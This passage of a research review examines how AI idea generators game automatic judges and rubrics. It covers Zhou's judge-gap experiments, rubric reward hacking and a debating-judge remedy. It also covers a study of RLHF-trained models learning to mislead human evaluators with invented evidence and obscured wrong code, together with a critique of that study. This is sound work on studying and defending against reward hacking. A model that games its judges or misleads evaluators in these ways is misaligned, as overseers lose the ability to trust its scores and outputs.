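Zhou's formula shows why low accuracy matters. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

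pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the correct answers that it rejects. Since *f* is at most 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − a.

In one of the runs, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of correct ones before training. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and 96.5% of correct ones, which gives a gap of about 0.72. (The average over the three runs was 0.74.)

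More than two thirds of the final gap existed before optimisation, because the judge was already lenient. With an accuracy of 0.209, the gap could be at most 0.791, and on average training moved it about four fifths of the way from its original size to that maximum.

The table shows how the gap varied with accuracy.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
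| Mathematics, short answers, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Mathematics, short answers, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Mathematics with written reasoning, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Factual questions, 4-billion-parameter model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The gap has a ceiling because a judge can accept at most all of the answers. In the experiments, training pushed the gap close to that ceiling when accuracy was low. If this carries over to research questions, the danger is greatest for a generator that seldom writes a worthwhile one. If one question in five were worth pursuing, a judge could accept nearly all of them, and there would be no answer key to check its verdicts against.

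This kind of failure isn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 as both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three runs but not in the other two. A strict judge also leaves less to exploit. The effect was weaker in a Llama model that initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

Selection without any training produced a similar gap. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them without running them. Choosing the program the judge rated highest, rather than one at random, raised the share that passed the judge from about 47% to about 88%, but the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. About a twentieth of the rise in score was real, compared with a fifth in the invented example of picking the best of sixteen questions.

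### Why three judges were little better than one

Adding judges from other developers may guard against gaming, because a trick that works on one model might fail on another. Zhou had a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model judge the same answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted in the run where the panel did best.

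| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three together | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B (not on the panel) | 56.9% | 76.6% |

After training, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers and 64% of the correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was correct. Averaged over the three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

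Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer can only assess how plausible an answer looks, and what looks plausible to one model tends to look plausible to others. If every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, making wrong answers more plausible raises the panel's false-positive rate too. Zhou proves this for unanimity, majority voting and any other rule under which an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

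Shared errors account for only about eight percentage points of the 55%. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or about 47%, of the wrong answers, because each was easy to convince on its own. More worryingly, Llama and Gemma became easier to convince even though neither was used in the training.

Training against the panel didn't help either. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. A larger Qwen model that wasn't used in the reward also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% compared with 56%.

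Zhou's experiment shows that agreement between model families can grow while quality stays the same. Such agreement is a common defence of automatic evaluation in research ideation. For example, FirstResearch's ranking held up when a second model family rescored the proposals, and three models voted for the ideas from Tong and colleagues' trained generator.

### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, which stayed in view. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a test on 128 problems. Zhou's requirement reduced that rate to 1.2%.

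A judge that really works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate:

f ≤ 1 − s

where *s* is the judge's accuracy on those problems. The Qwen judge solved about 93% of them when it worked alone, so an independent version of it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. A rate of 71.9% is ten times that, which means that the judge told to recompute was mostly following the answer in front of it.

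Zhou also used a version of this judge, which solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer, as the training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so a judge that is hard to fool stops the score from inflating but doesn't necessarily improve the generator.

The remedy depends on the judge's ability to do the task. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the mathematics experiments, the judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its own solutions were in effect a fairly good answer key for marking a generator held down to 20%.

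Nobody has tested an equivalent for research questions, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work, so what follows is inference. A judge of non-obviousness could, before seeing a candidate question, read the background papers and list the questions any competent reader would ask next. For the paper on alternating reasoning and actions, the list might include whether the written thoughts cause the actions. A candidate that matched an item on the list would count as obvious, however original it sounded. To assess novelty, the judge could search for the closest earlier work using only the topic, before reading the candidate's account of what is new.

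This safeguard would be weaker than it is in mathematics, where a candidate that differs from the judge's answer fails. A research question would pass if it differed from the judge's list of obvious questions, which a pointless question can do as easily as a brilliant one. To assess worth, the judge would have to commit to which problems in the field matter, and a generator would then be penalised for noticing an important problem that the judge had missed. The rubrics that Goel and colleagues used come closer to a real commitment, because a model wrote them from a published solution before any plan existed, but a new research question has no published solution to draw on.

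### Rubrics under pressure

Rubrics also set a judge's criteria in advance, and in 2026 several groups tested how well rubrics work when systems are optimised against them. The groups used medical and scientific questions rather than research proposals, and mostly relied on stronger models to judge real quality.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader that is often wrong, and against GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. At regular intervals, they asked three leading models whether the Qwen model deserved the credit it had just started to earn on particular rubric items.

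| Training grader | Subject | New credits that all three models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% at the start, 65% at the end |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% at the start, 75% at the end |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Both graders wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues probably undercount the mistakes, because they counted one only when all three models rejected the credit.

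This supports the view that a better judge is worth having, as does a separate check against rubrics written by doctors. On those rubrics, the model trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training.

However, a good grader can't make up for a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, three leading models applying the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

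The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and only about 9% to things it should avoid. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence for this explanation is correlational, and no person compared the answers. Goel and colleagues' experts saw similar faults in research plans but still preferred the trained model's plans overall.

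In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the rise, peak and fall directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark its answers to a different set of medical questions. The model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by 21.5 points from its peak. A uniformly harsh or lenient judge can't produce this pattern, because a constant bias shifts a curve without changing its shape, but a judge whose errors change as the answers change could.

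Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every training step, so that no single item is always worth satisfying. This raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. It reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and the score in science still fell by 16.4 points from its peak. The best scores during training were similar with and without the method, so stopping at the right moment would have worked about as well. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing a rubric's defects before training begins.

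### Training on research ideas

*Debate as Reward* gives the most detailed account of judge gaming during training for research ideas. Salimi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose a method for a given research question. They took each question from a published paper and removed all traces of the solution. Only the judge had access to the paper's own idea, and it gave a reward of 1 if the generated idea matched the paper's core method and 0 otherwise.

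Salimi and colleagues rewarded the generator for similarity to a real paper rather than for novelty, because models detect similarity more reliably. A generator trained this way learns to propose what successful researchers proposed. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favour familiar kinds of work over ideas that would change a field.

The generator could game the judge even though the judge had a hidden answer to compare against. While trying more than 50 versions of the judge's prompt, the researchers saw ideas that were far too long, full of specific but irrelevant detail, or too vague to be wrong. In a more elaborate exploit, the generator got the judge to do part of the work the judge was supposed to be marking.

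In response, they replaced the single judge with a panel of three, all running on the same model. Two analysts break the idea and the hidden paper into their main components and argue about whether these match, and an evaluator reads the argument and decides. To compare the panel with the single judge, seven experts labelled 177 generated ideas as matching or not matching the hidden paper.

| Judge | Rewarded ideas that really matched (precision) | Matching ideas that it rewarded (recall) | Overall accuracy |
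|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one verdict | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Debating panel | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

The panel never rewarded an idea that didn't deserve it, but it missed 70% of the ideas that did and was slightly less accurate overall. Salimi and colleagues consider this a good trade because a false reward teaches the generator to exploit the judge, while a missed reward only wastes an example. That is reasonable, but a judge that approves only the most obvious matches may also narrow what the generator learns to write.

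The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The published accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas really matched, and that the panel rewarded only about 17 of them in each test. With so few awards, having no false ones is compatible with a true precision as low as 0.84, which is no better than the single judge's. Salimi and colleagues also developed the judge on the same 177 cases they used to report its performance, and no fixed set of cases can include tricks that a generator has yet to discover.

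A larger panel was not always better. Precision was 0.91 with one analyst and one evaluator, and fell to 0.78 with no analyst. But adding a critic and another analyst to an earlier four-role version reduced recall to 0.20.

Blind ratings by human experts suggest that the training improved the ideas. The experts used a scale from 1 to 5 to score ideas for 30 open research questions that doctoral candidates had supplied.

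| Generator | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Model trained to imitate papers | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Model trained with the debating judge | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

The experts found the trained model's ideas more novel and more likely to be effective, but slightly less feasible. However, the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel, an advantage the untrained model didn't have. By a model judge's ratings on one set of questions, training alone produced about 0.37 of the 0.51-point gain in novelty, and the selection produced the rest. The sample of thirty questions was also small, and nobody tried the ideas out.

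*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained idea generators to suit individual researchers. Two doctoral researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, and a separate reward model learned each rater's taste. The generator's reward was the predicted taste score minus penalties for excessive length, bad formatting and five weaknesses, including lack of novelty. Another model rewrote every idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording would not raise the score.

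The human results are positive but could be luck. In blind comparisons with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, one researcher preferred ideas from the generator trained to suit them in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, they would have picked the trained generator's ideas in at least 36 of the 60 pairs about 8% of the time. Neither researcher compared the generator with its untrained version, so their choices don't show what training added.

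Gu and colleagues trained a version of the generator without the five quality penalties. Its reward came mainly from a model that imitated the ratings of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model judges. When Terra itself compared the two versions, it preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 pairs. Optimising against the imitation had moved the ideas away from what Terra preferred, and the penalties prevented much of that drift. Removing the neutral rewriting made less difference, with Terra preferring the full version in 45 of 76 pairs. Because Terra supplied both the original ratings and the final verdicts, these results don't show whether the ideas were good.

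### Hypotheses with known answers

The strongest evidence that a model can get better ideas by selecting among candidates comes from a pre-registered study by Yang and Shi, who fixed their predictions and tests before collecting the data. They drew the hypotheses from two collections of experiments with known results, so every hypothesis could be checked. One collection lists the measured accuracy of every image-recognition network in a fixed family. A typical hypothesis is that changing one part of a network helps less when another part is missing. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses of this kind, 198 are true.

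They wanted hypotheses that were true and that other models did not expect. For each hypothesis, other models estimated how likely it was, and Yang and Shi adjusted these estimates to fit how often such claims are really true. A set of hypotheses then scores:

R = sum of (T − π)

where *T* is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, and π is the adjusted probability. A true hypothesis that the other models gave a 30% chance earns 0.7, and a false one with the same chance costs 0.3. A set scores above zero if more of its hypotheses are true than the other models expected.

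When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote only ten hypotheses, R averaged 1.10. When it wrote 30 and selected ten in a second step, R averaged 2.87, and the share that were true rose from 79% to 83%. The selection instructions asked for hypotheses that Sonnet believed but expected other models to doubt. Selecting the ten most likely to be true brought no improvement. Picking ten at random from the same pools gave an R of 1.32, so selection by the model improved R by 1.55 over chance, with no experiment to guide it.

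This is evidence against the idea that models can recognise only whether a hypothesis sounds good. It is weaker evidence about optimising against a judge, because an automatic search found the selection instructions using a score based on the true results. The gain also depends on a small number of recurring hypotheses. Without the ten that contributed most, the original advantage fell from 1.77 to 0.07. Yang and Shi tested the full method with only one generator on one collection.

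They ran the same kind of search but optimised for a model judge's ratings of novelty and quality instead. The table shows the results behind the fall in true hypotheses mentioned earlier. In it, "networks" refers to the first collection and "settings" refers to a second one about how to configure training.

| Generator and collection | True hypotheses: ordinary → optimised for the judge | Judge's rating, from 2 to 20 |
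|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, networks | 79% → 43% | not rated |
| Claude Opus 5.5, networks | 87% → 28% | 8.25 → 8.88 |
| GPT-6 Astra, networks | 69% → 26% | 8.04 → 8.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, settings | 82% → 43% | 8.12 → 9.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, settings | 90% → 42% | 8.17 → 9.96 |
| GPT-6 Astra, settings | 89% → 35% | 8.33 → 8.63 |

The search had produced instructions that banned two kinds of hypothesis because experts would find them obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. Someone looking for surprises might accept the part of the loss that came from avoiding them. But on the second collection, the optimised hypotheses were also true less often than ordinary ones of the same kind (35% to 43%, compared with 80% to 96%).

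A second judge, GPT-6 Astra, rated the optimised hypotheses higher for novelty and lower for quality in all six cases. The drop in quality ratings showed part of the problem, but adding the two ratings together hid it because the total hardly changed.

The two searches used the same optimiser with different objectives. The comparison is only a case study, because each result comes from one successful search, and the search based on true results worked in only one of two attempts. A third search, which counted true hypotheses and ignored surprise, produced cautious instructions. Truth alone was also a poor target, much as measured results led Si and colleagues' generator towards small, reliable changes.

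### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A search of arXiv found no study in which researchers trained a generator of research questions on a novelty judge and then tested the questions with blind experts or by pursuing them. In the studies described so far, when experts judged the output of trained generators, they judged plans or ideas, not research questions.

The closest case concerns peer-review questions rather than research questions. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to ask what a reviewer might ask about a finished paper. Human experts judged whether each of 572 questions took real thought to answer, drew on evidence in the paper, and concerned its actual content. A reward model trained on these judgements predicted new ones with 72% accuracy, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without special training. This reward model was then used to train a 32-billion-parameter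 question generator.

People then scored the questions on the same three criteria, with one point for each.

| Source of the questions | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.57 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.05 |

The trained generator did about as well as much larger models of the time and less than half as well as people. The table omits Qwen3-32B, which Sharma and colleagues compare with IntelliAsk on other tasks, so we can't tell from the human scores how much the reward training contributed.

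An earlier, smaller model that only imitated reviewers' questions picked up their phrasing and tone but not their depth. Sharma and colleagues conclude that imitation captures style and that reinforcement learning against a reward based on human marks can go further. Their criteria, which did not include novelty or importance, make this easier than it would be for research questions, because a reader can check the paper to see whether a reviewer's question draws on real evidence.

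## Whether experts are harder to mislead than models

In 2024, blind reviewers gave a machine-written research proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an average overall score of 6 out of 10. It described a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answers. A human-written proposal on the same topic averaged 5.5. Experts who were looking for copying later matched the machine-written proposal's method, step by step, to a 2023 paper, and that paper's authors agreed with them.

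Most of the evidence against model judges, including RQ-Bench, uses experts as the standard. If experts often make mistakes like this one, a model that disagrees with them may sometimes be right, and a generator that earns higher scores from them may not be producing better questions.

### The first large comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) collected those reviews for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, the study whose ideas 43 researchers later carried out. They recruited 104 researchers in language processing. Forty-nine wrote one proposal each, on topics such as coding, factual accuracy and bias, and 79 wrote reviews (24 did both). For every human proposal, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It expanded the distinct ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a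 tournament judged by a model. Si also chose the best of the agent's proposals by hand to form a third group.

The table shows the average scores from 298 reviews, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Human ideas | Generated ideas, ranked by a model | Generated ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
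| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues ran the first large study in which experts rated machine-written research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the team counted each review, idea or reviewer once, but the difference in feasibility could easily be chance. The novelty lead disappeared once researchers had carried out some of the ideas.

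The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Three quarters of the writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

A model rewrote all the proposals in the same style to hide which ones were machine-generated, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts then identified the source correctly only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Length could still have swayed the reviewers, since the generated proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. So could exaggerated claims, which a rewrite that preserves content would leave in place.

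Reviewers' overall scores correlated with their novelty scores (0.725) but hardly at all with their feasibility scores (0.097). If reviewers formed their overall opinions by weighing novelty heavily and feasibility little, a generator could raise its scores by making ideas sound newer, and would lose little by making them harder to carry out.

### How little experts agree

Si and colleagues measured agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked how often the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 66.0% for papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and 71.9% for ICLR submissions about language models in 2024. Reviewers apparently find it easier to agree about finished papers.

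A rough calculation shows what this disagreement does to any test of a judge. Suppose each idea is simply good or bad, and each half of the reviewers is right with probability p, independently of the other half. The two halves then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.561 gives p ≈ 0.67, so even a perfect judge would match one half of the reviewers only about 67% of the time.

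The best model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, agreed with the experts 53.3% of the time, and the worst, the AI Scientist reviewer, 43.3%. The models also had an easier test than the experts, because Si and colleagues compared the models with the average of all of an idea's reviews, which is less noisy than the average of half used for the experts. However, the published percentages fit a test set of only 60 ideas (32 out of 60 is 53.3%), so the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and the best model could have been as good as the experts or no better than chance.

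Experts often disagree about legal arguments as well as research ideas. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of legal arguments and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs. When experts agree this little, one expert's verdict on a single idea is weak evidence of its quality.

### Experts who looked for the source

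Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to presume that machine-written research documents were copied and to search for the originals. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from a slightly scaled-down version of Si and colleagues' agent, the four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers from AI Scientist. Experts gave a document a 5 if its method corresponded one to one with methods in one or two earlier papers, and a 4 if a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

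The authors confirmed scores of 5 for seven documents and 4 for another five. These 12 documents make up 24% of the total, or 36% if the cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors are included. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", where the 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph".

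The blind reviewers probably missed this because they were scoring novelty, feasibility and other criteria, and had no reason to suspect a hidden source. A simple keyword search can also miss the source when old methods have new names. The reviews took 32 minutes each on average, and only 80 of the 298 linked to an earlier paper to explain why an idea wasn't novel. Reviewers who don't already know the source are unlikely to find it in that time, and the idea will look original to them if it resembles nothing they remember.

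However, the 24% has no baseline, because nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way. Experts who expect copying may also find it too readily, and in four cases the original authors lowered the score by two points or more. Many respectable human papers would earn a 4, since combining two or three earlier methods is ordinary research. The 14% of documents with one-to-one matches is a more reliable figure.

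Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could detect copying in 480 proposals that GPT-4o had paraphrased from one paper each. When given the source paper, GPT-4o recognised 89.0% of the copies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.8%. When the models had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rates fell to 68.5% and 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it received. The test included no original proposals, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

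These models were good at comparing two texts but much worse at finding the right text to compare, and a specialist's memory helps most with finding it. Newer systems have not clearly solved this problem, since the search-based judges that Xin and colleagues tested often missed the original source of an idea that had already been published.

### When people are the target

A generator trained on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could learn to exploit people's weaknesses as well as a model's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers.

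In one task, the generator chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chat answers. In the other task, the generator wrote programs and earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people also check programs with two or three simple tests.

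People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after training |
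|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People's approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the generator's training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained generator invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

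*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, identified serious faults in the training behind these results. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for how good it sounded. The generator saw only a short extract, which lacked enough information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer generator that could read it all, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

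Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their own control experiment doesn't support that. When they removed the text again but kept the newer generator, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the reward hacking did not return, so the change of generator or one of their smaller changes must also have mattered. They re-ran only the story task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task has a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

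The original study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training on human preferences produces misleading models. It is better evidence of what happens when the training judge cannot check the facts, because the evaluators did accept more wrong outputs, despite the problems in training. Judges of research questions often cannot check the facts either, since nobody yet knows the answers. But the study's evaluators were not specialists assessing research in their own field, and they had only a few minutes per item.

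*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that only checking the references can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced, and that the usual process of collecting preferences skips this laborious step. Specialists skip checking too. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), 25 AI researchers compared persuasive dialogues, and their comments suggested that explicit calculations conferred "a sense of authority" even when readers had not fully verified them.

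### Grant panels and unfamiliar work

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject work because it is new. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a competition for research proposals on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored about 15 of the 150 proposals, assigned at random, without knowing who had written them. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of all pairs of its standard subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

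Scores rose slightly with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of the proposals did worse. In a linear model, the estimated difference between the least and most novel proposals was 2.67 points out of 10, after adjusting for topic, the author's record and features of the write-up such as its number of references.

Most of the difference depends on that adjustment. Without it, the difference was 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The estimate also uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Boudreau and colleagues cannot rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse, since a new pair of keywords may reflect either a breakthrough or muddled thinking.

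Other evidence supports this. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Riskier projects were renewed at markedly lower rates by all four of its measures of risk, including how disruptive the work was and how far it departed from the investigator's earlier research. *Peer review* (2022) reports that in an experiment with mock reviews, a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did.

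This seems to conflict with the 2024 idea study, in which reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered more novel. But those reviewers judged novelty themselves, while Boudreau and colleagues measured it by counting keywords. Experts may like ideas that seem new to them and still mark down those furthest from anything they know. If so, a generator trained to please experts would learn to write ideas that are recognisably novel but not too strange.

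The competition also showed that evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. This result is more secure than the one about novelty because evaluators were assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more faults. If so, a proposal can score well partly because its reviewers don't know the field well enough to see its faults.

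### What a larger panel can fix

In the same competition, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. Differences between evaluators explained 19%, since some people mark more generously than others. More evaluators help with this kind of noise. If r is the share of variation in single scores that comes from the proposal, the share for an average over k independent evaluators is:

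kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.26 between evaluators, the share of variation in average scores that isn't noise is 0.51 for three evaluators and 0.83 for fourteen, about the number who scored each proposal in the competition. The 2024 idea study had two to four reviewers per idea. If they were about as consistent as the competition's evaluators, around half of the variation in the ideas' average scores was noise.

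The formula counts everything the evaluators agree on as a property of the proposal, including any prejudice they share. If all fourteen distrust unfamiliar work, their average score will be stable but unfair to it. Averaging can also put more novel ideas at a disadvantage. *Choose Your Moments* notes that these ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings, so an agency that funds proposals by average score is less likely to fund them.

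### Cost and shared errors

Each review in the 2024 idea study took 32 minutes and cost $25. The plain prompt that Sternlicht and colleagues tested cost less than a cent per idea. The mathematics training run that used real experiments as its reward had 10,240 ideas. One expert review of each would have taken about 5,400 hours and cost $256,000, compared with about $85 for the model.

The expense of consulting experts protects them, because a generator can't query them thousands of times to learn what they overlook. That protection is lost when someone builds a cheap model to predict their ratings. For *ForeSci* (2026), a test of judgement about the direction of AI research, three people rated how persuasive each of 1,200 answers was, without seeing what had happened later. Small statistical models then learned to predict the average rating. *ForeSci* uses these predictions only to evaluate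 answers. If they were used as a training reward, they would favour persuasive answers, whether or not those answers turned out to be right.

Experts are most useful as a second check if their errors differ from the training judge's, and to some extent they do. In the legal study, the model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, while neither law graduate ranked them last. The AI researchers who compared dialogues cared more about emotional appeal, while model judges cared more about structured logic. A generator that has learned one model's quirks will therefore not automatically persuade a panel of experts.

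But the errors of experts and models are also correlated. Reward models learn from people's preferences, and the generator that Wen and colleagues trained against such models also misled people it had never encountered. Experts also share tastes with one another. Other reviewers gave higher overall scores to the proposals Si chose by hand than to those a model had ranked highest (5.34 against 4.85). Si may have picked better ideas, or ideas that appeal to most researchers in the field.

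Expert judgement is a fair check when it played no part in producing the work, as in the study by Goel and colleagues, where machine learning experts preferred the trained generator's plans. It is a weaker check when a developer has kept revising a system until a panel approves, or trained it on predictions of what the panel would say, because the system has then been optimised for the panel's approval. New experts would be a better check than the original panel, but they may well have the same weaknesses. Asking them to trace an idea's sources as well as rate its novelty gives them some protection against being misled, because if they find an earlier paper with the same method, they will know the idea isn't new, however persuasively it is worded.
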